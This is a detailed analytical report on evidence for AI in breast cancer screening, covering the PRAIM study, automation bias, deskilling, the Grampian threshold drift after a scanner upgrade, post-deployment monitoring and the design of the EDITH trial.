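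Derby's 8 missed cancers are a concern because both human readers had flagged 7 of them, so they were probably not subtle. But the miss rate of 8.8% is almost the same as that of Google's AI, which missed 8.7% of the cancers found at screening and still outperformed the first reader when cancers diagnosed later were also counted. Derby counted only the cancers that humans found, which favours the human readers. If the AI had been Derby's second reader, those 7 women would have gone to arbitration, since the first reader had flagged them all. The danger would be greatest if the AI cleared examinations by itself.

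### PRAIM and the choice to use AI

PRAIM is the largest of these studies, with 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. Eisemann and colleagues studied Vara MG, software that tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also has a "safety net" that shows an alert if a radiologist clears an examination the AI rates as highly suspicious. The alert marks the area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

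In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw the safety-net alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. After the usual consensus meeting, 541 of these women were recalled, and 204 of those recalled (38%, a high share for screening) had cancer. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The outcomes for women whose radiologists rejected the alert will become clear only with follow-up.

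In the main analysis, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, so, as with MASAI, it is unclear how much of the rise is overdiagnosis. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, and an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. Suppose an AI has no effect, and a clinic has 1,000 easy examinations with 2 cancers and 1,000 difficult ones with 10. If radiologists use the AI for 600 of the easy examinations and 400 of the difficult ones, they will find 5.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with the AI and 6.8 without it, so the AI will seem to have lowered detection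 by almost a quarter.

Similarly, in Germany the software rated 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The groups' radiologists also differed, because some used the AI much more than others. To correct for these differences, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's rating. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

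| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −3% |

More than half of the rise in detection therefore comes from the adjustment, and so does the finding that recalls did not increase. The adjustment is reasonable, and the rise in detection barely changed when the researchers also accounted for age, breast density and screening round. They also ran a placebo test, in which the method should have found no effect, and it found an effect of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This makes a large error less likely, but a bias of up to about 10% in either direction remains possible. For example, the adjustment could not correct for cases where a radiologist glanced at an image,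 felt uneasy and switched to the older viewer, because there would be no usable record of why they switched.

### Automation bias

People who work with automated advice tend to accept it even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known test of this in mammography, a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

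| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA (2023) summarised the result as a serious impairment "at every level of expertise". The size of the drop would probably be different in a clinic, because the study used no real AI, the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first 10, and a wrong rating on the scale does not always mean a wrong decision about recall.

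*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real product and measured missed cancers directly. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their eyes also stopped on slightly fewer points per second with AI, which fits a less thorough search.

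The danger came from the areas the AI left unmarked, not from its wrong flags. On 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Even without AI, the readers wanted to recall most of these women, so their errors overlapped heavily with the AI's. With the AI's marks, they examined the marked areas and dismissed more of them.

In the earlier arithmetic, the reader finds 7.5 of the 25 cancers that the AI misses. If seeing the AI's output first reduced that number by the same proportion, the reader would find only about 4, and the pair would flag 79 of 100 cancers instead of 82.5. Neither a test of the AI alone nor a simulation that reused the reader's old decisions could reveal this loss.

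The study suggests setting thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss extra marks. But reading takes longer when there are more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes that the readers had little experience with AI. They also saw far more AI errors than they would in a clinic. More experience could teach them when to doubt the tool or make them rely on it more.

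PRAIM may show the same effect in routine work. The software rated examinations in both groups, but only radiologists using the AI could see the "normal" tags. Among examinations rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group's 154,891 (13 per 100,000) and 25 in the control group's 107,164 (23 per 100,000). Radiologists using the AI also read normal-tagged examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds against 30 for those with no tag. The difference in cancers found is borderline statistically significant, and the radiologists' choice of when to use the AI may have caused it. If the tags caused the difference, they led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

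AI advice can also improve a reader's search. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a reader study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew their attention to suspicious areas. In the same clinic, the absence of a mark can mislead radiologists when the AI misses a cancer. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the cancers that the AI misses become harder for anyone to catch.

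Having people reach their own decision before they see the AI's opinion gives some protection. In Grampian, readers saw the AI's opinion only after ordinary double reading was complete. PRAIM's safety net also appears only after the radiologist has made a decision, although its normal tags can appear earlier. A service could make it a safety requirement that at least one person records a decision before seeing the AI's. This would not stop arbitrators from giving the AI's opinion too much or too little weight, and better explanations may not either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which radiologists were misled by the AI's wrong advice even when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced it.

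### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made with AI. People who get used to AI may also become worse at working without it. This matters for safety because people still have to read the examinations that the AI can't process, which made up 10.4% of the total in Grampian.

Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy. A Polish study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The adenoma detection rate in these procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The doctors may have become less watchful, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload could also explain the drop.

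In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors in a Norwegian trial before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
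| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval.

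Both studies could still be right, because the Polish measure counts adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure excludes the tiny ones that a less watchful doctor might be most likely to miss. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, which could hide some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage. On this evidence, lasting loss of skill is a plausible hazard, but nobody has yet shown that it is common. A breast screening service could check for it by having its readers regularly read a sample of examinations without AI and comparing their results over the years.

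### The earlier generation of software

An earlier example is computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography, which the FDA first approved in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. In early tests on old mammograms, it marked most of the visible cancers that radiologists had missed. American clinics adopted it widely.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a comparison of 43 American facilities, 7 of which had started using computer-aided detection (CAD). At those 7, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, without a clear gain in sensitivity. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 either way.

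The early tests measured whether the software marked cancers, but results in clinics depended on how radiologists responded to the marks. Most marks were false. Warren and colleagues cite a British study in which CAD made 1.59 false marks per examination. With one cancer in every 125 women, a reader would have to dismiss about 200 false marks for each woman with cancer. A reader who has learned to dismiss nearly every mark may well dismiss a mark on a real cancer, and some readers may also have searched unmarked areas less carefully.

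Google's AI made 0.12 false marks per examination, or about 15 for each woman with cancer. Services also use today's software differently from CAD, which only added marks to a reading that would have happened anyway. Newer tools can replace a reading or determine how many people read an examination. The best recent evidence comes from actual screening, including the MASAI trial, where radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers without recalling more healthy women.

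The results are much weaker on average. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million examinations. Programmes with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as ordinary double reading (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07) and recalled the same share of women. Some studies used old mammograms, which tends to favour radiologists, so the pooled figure probably understates what AI can add when people act on its flags.

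## Do the figures hold elsewhere and later, and how soon would harm be noticed?

A performance figure applies to one version of an AI reading images from particular X-ray machines. It can change a lot when the AI moves to a new clinic or the clinic upgrades its machines. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran Mia on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019 in Grampian, Scotland. Grampian later used Mia in the GEMINI study, but this earlier test did not affect any woman's care.

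### The software upgrade in Grampian

Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1. Its maker, Kheiron, supplied a threshold of 0.1117, but nobody had tested Mia on the model of X-ray machine that Grampian used. At that threshold Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC of 0.95 would have looked excellent on its own.

The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of local examinations with known outcomes, and Kheiron used it to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the share of women flagged rose suddenly on each of four X-ray units, on different dates that coincided with the upgrade of each unit's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's sensitivity and specificity stayed about the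 same, so the problem did not show in the human results.

Kheiron then set separate thresholds for images taken before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). Together they reduced the share of women flagged to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example, three women with cancer scored 9, 7 and 4, and four women without cancer scored 8, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the AI flags scores of 6 or more, and an upgrade then raises or lowers every score by 3 points.

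| | Women with cancer flagged | Women without cancer flagged | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.83 |
| Every score 3 points higher | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.83 |
| Every score 3 points lower | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.83 |

In a real upgrade, some scores would move more than others, so AUC might change slightly. But a service could check AUC after every upgrade and still not notice that its threshold no longer worked.

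The scores in Grampian rose. A rise is easier to notice than a fall because staff would soon have too many examinations to arbitrate. A fall would be more dangerous because the AI would miss more cancers, but recalls would also drop and specificity would rise, which managers might welcome.

### What resetting the threshold can hide

De Vries and colleagues tested the new thresholds on 45,444 examinations, leaving out those that Kheiron had used to set them.

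| | Original threshold | New thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women flagged | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) |
| Without cancer | 21,631 | 5,619 |
| With cancer found at screening | 298 of 303 | 277 of 303 |

The new thresholds avoided about 760 false flags for each additional cancer missed. That is a good trade even if detecting one cancer is worth 227 false alarms, the highest estimate by Abbey and colleagues. Still, a report that gave only the fall in recall rate would leave out the 21 additional missed cancers.

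Kheiron's method set the threshold where sensitivity and specificity were closest to equal. Like the software that aims for equal error rates, this involves a value judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer detected. A service that wanted Mia to flag only 5% of women would need higher thresholds and would miss more cancers.

The study also provides little evidence about sensitivity after the upgrade. According to the dates in the published analysis code, one unit received the new software in 2016, two in the last two months of the study period, and another after the study period ended. Most of the post-upgrade images therefore came from a single unit, and the test included only 31 cancers from that unit. Mia flagged 26 of them, a sensitivity of 84% (95% confidence interval 66% to 95%).

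A service that adjusted its threshold only to bring the recall rate back to normal would know even less. If an upgrade caused the AI to score faint cancers more like normal tissue, the new threshold could restore the recall rate while sensitivity stayed low. To check sensitivity, the service needs new images from women known to have cancer, which take time to collect. Kheiron used 97 cancers to set the later threshold. Grampian's screening found about 150 a year, so it would need almost eight months to find that many. Until then, the service could go back to two human readers.

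### Groups that an average conceals

NHS Digital warned that an AI with high overall sensitivity can still miss many cancers in a small group. An AI might do worse in women with dense breasts, because dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. Younger women are more likely to have dense breasts. An AI might also do worse in women from some ethnic groups, or women with a rare type of tumour, if its training data include few of them.

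Differences in false alarms between groups are fairly easy to measure because nearly all screened women are cancer-free. Differences in missed cancers are much harder to measure, as Mia's results on Grampian's five X-ray units show (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Unit | Women | Cancers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13,104 | 94 | 93.6% (86.6–97.6) | 87.8% (87.2–88.3) |
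| 2 | 9,960 | 78 | 92.3% (84.0–97.1) | 86.2% (85.5–86.8) |
| 3 | 13,000 | 95 | 90.5% (82.8–95.6) | 88.7% (88.1–89.2) |
| 4 | 8,541 | 31 | 83.9% (66.3–94.5) | 87.3% (86.6–88.0) |
| 5 | 839 | 5 | 100% (47.8–100) | 85.0% (82.4–87.4) |

The differences in specificity are at most 4 percentage points, but they are highly statistically significant. Sensitivity differs by 10 percentage points between units 1 and 4, but chance could easily explain that difference.

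The same problem arises with ethnic groups, since the women in the Scottish study were mostly white. Suppose a minority group had supplied 15 of the 303 cancers and Mia had flagged 12 of them. The group's sensitivity would be 80%, but the confidence interval would run from 52% to 96%. To have a good chance of telling a sensitivity of 60% from one of 80%, researchers need about 80 cancers in each group. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 10,000 women from the minority group. A developer who reports "no significant difference between groups" may have had too few cancers to detect one.

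Tumour types are easier to study in a large screening programme. The Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), covers 117,709 examinations and 937 cancers. The published tables can be combined to show how many invasive cancers of each kind got the top score of 10, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers:

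| Type of invasive cancer | Cancers | Top score, version 1.7 | Top score, version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luminal A | 508 | 409 (81%) | 444 (87%) |
| All other subtypes | 278 | 201 (72%) | 199 (72%) |
| – triple-negative | 51 | 31 (61%) | 32 (63%) |
| Grade 1 | 237 | 192 (81%) | 213 (90%) |
| Grade 2 | 311 | 248 (80%) | 258 (83%) |
| Grade 3 | 218 | 153 (70%) | 154 (71%) |

The newer version had an AUC of 0.928 for all cancers, up from 0.908. But among invasive cancers of known subtype, it was better only at flagging the slower-growing luminal A cancers. It was barely better at flagging grade 3 cancers.

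Although the study was large, it included only 51 triple-negative cancers. With version 2.1, the confidence interval for the share of these that received a top score runs from about 49% to 75%. Even 75% is well below the figure for luminal A, so the difference between the two types is probably real. It may be due more to the tumours than to the software, because some aggressive cancers grow so fast that they are not yet visible at the last screening before diagnosis. Even then, the woman is given an all-clear and later found to have a dangerous cancer.

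### Checking a new version

Vendors update their software often. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the number of interval cancers with a top score barely changed between versions, but 24 of the 200 lost their top score and 23 others gained one. Version 2.1 also gave top scores to 963 of the women who had had false alarms in ordinary screening, up from 774.

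Regulators are making it easier to release updates. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes American and European rules that let manufacturers update a model without a new approval. Manufacturers must describe in advance how they will collect data and retrain the model, and must monitor its quality in real use.

A Norwegian-style comparison needs a large archive and years of follow-up. British researchers have tried a quicker check with PERFORMS, a collection of test sets for human readers. Every reader in the NHS programme must take these tests of 60 examinations each, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*. In *Keeping AI on track* (2025), Taib, James and colleagues ran two consecutive versions of Lunit Insight MMG on ten of the sets, 600 cases in all, and compared the results with those of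 more than 1,200 people who took the same tests between 2012 and 2023.

| | Older version | Newer version | Human readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.94 | – |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| Sensitivity | – | 88.7% | 83.2% |

The two versions did not differ significantly in AUC or sensitivity. The newer one did at least as well as the human readers in each group of cancers. For example, it found 96% of spiculated masses, which have spiky edges, compared with 87% for the readers, and 89% of lesions larger than 20 mm, compared with 84%.

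This check is fast because the correct answers are already known. A hospital could run it before installing an update, and it should reveal a serious fault, but it is less useful for finding a small loss of sensitivity. In two PERFORMS sets described in Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography*, 70 of the 240 breasts had cancer. If the ten sets had a similar mix, they contained about 350 cancers, and a sensitivity of 88.7% would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The margin for a rare tumour type would be much wider.

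As with other enriched test sets, the human readers' specificity was far lower than in normal screening, so beating them on it means little.

PERFORMS also cannot test a hospital's own machines. An AI would give the stored images the same scores before and after an upgrade like Grampian's, so it would pass the test while flagging three times as many women in the clinic. The sets don't show how readers will respond to a new version either. A service therefore needs both a fixed test set, to see whether the AI has changed, and recent local images, to see whether the scores still suit the threshold.

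### How soon would a service notice?

Some warning signs appear within days and others take years. The table shows how many women a service must compare before and after a change to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The times assume a service the size of Grampian's, which screened about 18,600 women a year. The last column shows how many more women are affected by the time the service has screened the required number.

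| Warning sign | Women needed in each group | Time to screen the second group | Additional women affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged by the AI rises from 10% to 30% | 60 | About a day | 12 flagged |
| Recall rate rises from 4% to 5% | 6,700 | 4 months | 67 recalled |
| Detection falls from 6 to 5 per 1,000 | 86,000 | 4.6 years | 86 with an undetected cancer |
| Interval cancers rise by 20% from 1.76 per 1,000 | 245,000 | 13 years, plus follow-up | 86 with an interval cancer |

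*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of monitoring methods, raises the question of how many patients an AI would have to misclassify before anyone could detect a drop in performance. For these two changes in missed cancers, the number is about 86. A larger failure would be detected sooner. If detection fell by half, from 6 to 3 per 1,000 women, the service would have to screen about 7,800 women over five months to detect the drop, and about 23 cancers would have been missed by then.

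Counting interval cancers for only one year would shorten each woman's follow-up but require more women. The NHS limit for the first year after a screen is 0.65 invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women. Detecting a 20% rise from that rate would take about 660,000 women in each group.

The fastest checks provide the least information about missed cancers. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) proposed a check that needs no cancer diagnoses. They worked for Therapixel, a French company, and studied 36,581 results from an AI in four American centres. For each centre, they compared the share of examinations that the AI gave each score from 1 to 10 with a reference pattern. The average correlation was between 0.975 and 0.998, which they took to mean that the AI was behaving as expected. A low correlation could trigger an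 alert.

This check could quickly catch an upgrade like Grampian's. But only about 8 in 1,000 screened women have cancer. If the AI started giving all of them the lowest score, the share of women with any given score would change by less than 1 percentage point, which would probably not trigger the alert.

Control limits have a similar weakness. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow them from manufacturing, where engineers investigate any result outside the normal range of variation. Suppose a service screens 1,500 women a month, recalls 4% of them and finds 6 cancers per 1,000. With limits set at three standard deviations from the average, between 37 and 83 recalls a month would count as normal. The service would find an average of 9 cancers a month, with a normal range of about 0 to 18, so finding only one in a month would not trigger an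 investigation.

A service could get an earlier warning by checking the AI against cancers that a human reader flagged independently. Detecting a fall in the AI's sensitivity for these cancers from 90% to 80% would take about 200 cancers in each group, or roughly a year and a half of screening in Grampian. This is much faster than waiting for the detection rate to fall, but it can't show whether the AI has become worse at finding cancers that people miss.

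Services can also pool their results. English services together screen 245,000 women in about six weeks. They would still have to wait up to three years for interval cancers to appear, and pooling would hide a fault that affected only one hospital's machines.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

In the UK, manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring their products after sale. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a guide from the Royal College of Radiologists, covers what hospitals should do as well. It compares monitoring to an MOT, the regular roadworthiness test for British cars, and sets out four steps:

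1. **Keep an inventory.** Since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to list software that helps interpret X-ray images, with its current version and installation date.
2. **Decide what to monitor.** This includes how people use the AI, whether it processes all the relevant images on time, and how accurately it detects disease.
3. **Collect data.** Departments should compare the AI's results with pathology or patient outcomes where possible. They should also track how often the AI and human readers disagree, and compare results between scanners.
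4. **Act on problems.** Staff should contact the vendor and report harm or near misses to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA.

The college advises particular care after a change to the AI, the scanners or the image-processing software. In one example it gives, a hospital ran the old and updated versions of an AI tool that measures lung nodules on the same scans. The number of nodules differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up.

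The guidance also uses the Grampian study as an example, but describes it as if the AI had been in live use. It attributes the AI flagging nearly half of all women to the upgrade, when most of that came from using Kheiron's original threshold on an unfamiliar machine. It also says recalibration brought the recall rate in line with clinical expectations, but the recalibrated rate of 13.0% was still well above the human reader's.

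The college leaves hospitals to decide how often to audit, how many cases to include and what result should trigger action. It gives the example of a rise from 3% to 8%, over two audits, in disagreement between radiologists and an AI that detects collapsed lungs. The guidance does not say how many cases are needed to detect such a rise, but each audit would need about 320 for an 80% chance of doing so. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found that other official bodies also call for monitoring but offer little guidance on methods.

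*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI that reads tissue samples, recommends setting a warning threshold and a stop threshold in advance. It also recommends that every update have a plan for returning to the previous version. In breast screening, the stop threshold would have to rely mainly on fast signals, such as a sudden change in the share of women flagged, because proof of missed cancers would come far too late.

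### The EDITH trial

Britain's EDITH trial may be large enough to answer some questions that data from a single screening service cannot. According to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), it began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites and nearly 700,000 women. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in early December that recruitment was under way.

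ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025) describes the trial's design. The researchers randomly assign whole clinic days to ordinary double reading, AI as the second reader, or AI that sorts examinations. In the sorting arm, examinations with a very high score always go to arbitration, even if neither human reader wants a recall. Women take part unless they opt out. If the AI can't read a woman's images, two people read them, but she still counts in her clinic day's arm. The results will therefore describe each pathway as a service would run it.

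The researchers randomly assign each centre one AI product. Each centre starts with a short set-up period in which two people read the images as usual and can also see the AI's result, according to the University of Warwick. Staff use this time to check that the system works and to get used to it.

The two main outcomes have different tests:

- **Cancer detection rate.** The researchers will test whether each AI arm finds more cancers than the control arm, and regard 1 more per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain.
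- **Recall rate.** An AI arm passes if it causes no more than 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women. The researchers chose this margin together with patient and public representatives.

The recall margin is strict. In the Spanish AITIC trial, AI added about 7 recalls per 1,000 women, so it would have failed. An AI that found 1 more cancer per 1,000 women and caused 2 more recalls would add only one false alarm for each extra cancer found.

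The registered plan is for 660,000 women, so each arm should have about 220,000. A simple calculation suggests that either test needs about 150,000 per arm, so the trial has some room to allow for similar results within the same clinic day or centre.

The trial has much less power to compare products or groups of women. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported a plan to use five AI products. If each covered a fifth of the women, there would be about 44,000 women per arm for each product. One more cancer per 1,000 women would mean 44 more cancers, but chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 55. An ethnic group that made up 5% of participants would have about 100 cancers per arm, and a difference of more than a quarter could still be due to chance. A product that works poorly, either overall or for some women, could therefore go unnoticed in a successful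 trial.

To help with this, the researchers plan to run a separate study towards the end of the trial, testing the different AI products on the same stored mammograms. They will compare accuracy by age, ethnicity, breast density, social circumstances and type of X-ray machine. Using the same mammograms for every product removes much of the chance variation between centres, but it cannot show how readers would respond to each product. The researchers also intend to develop a monitoring method for national use.

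Interval cancers are a secondary outcome in EDITH, and the researchers will do the main analysis before they have counted them. If about 3 women per 1,000 have an interval cancer within three years, each arm will have roughly 660 such cancers. By the same simple calculation, that is enough to detect a rise of about 16%, which is below MASAI's 20% margin. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve women over the next three years. Those screened at the end of 2029 will need three more years of follow-up, so the full count of interval cancers is unlikely before the end of 2032.
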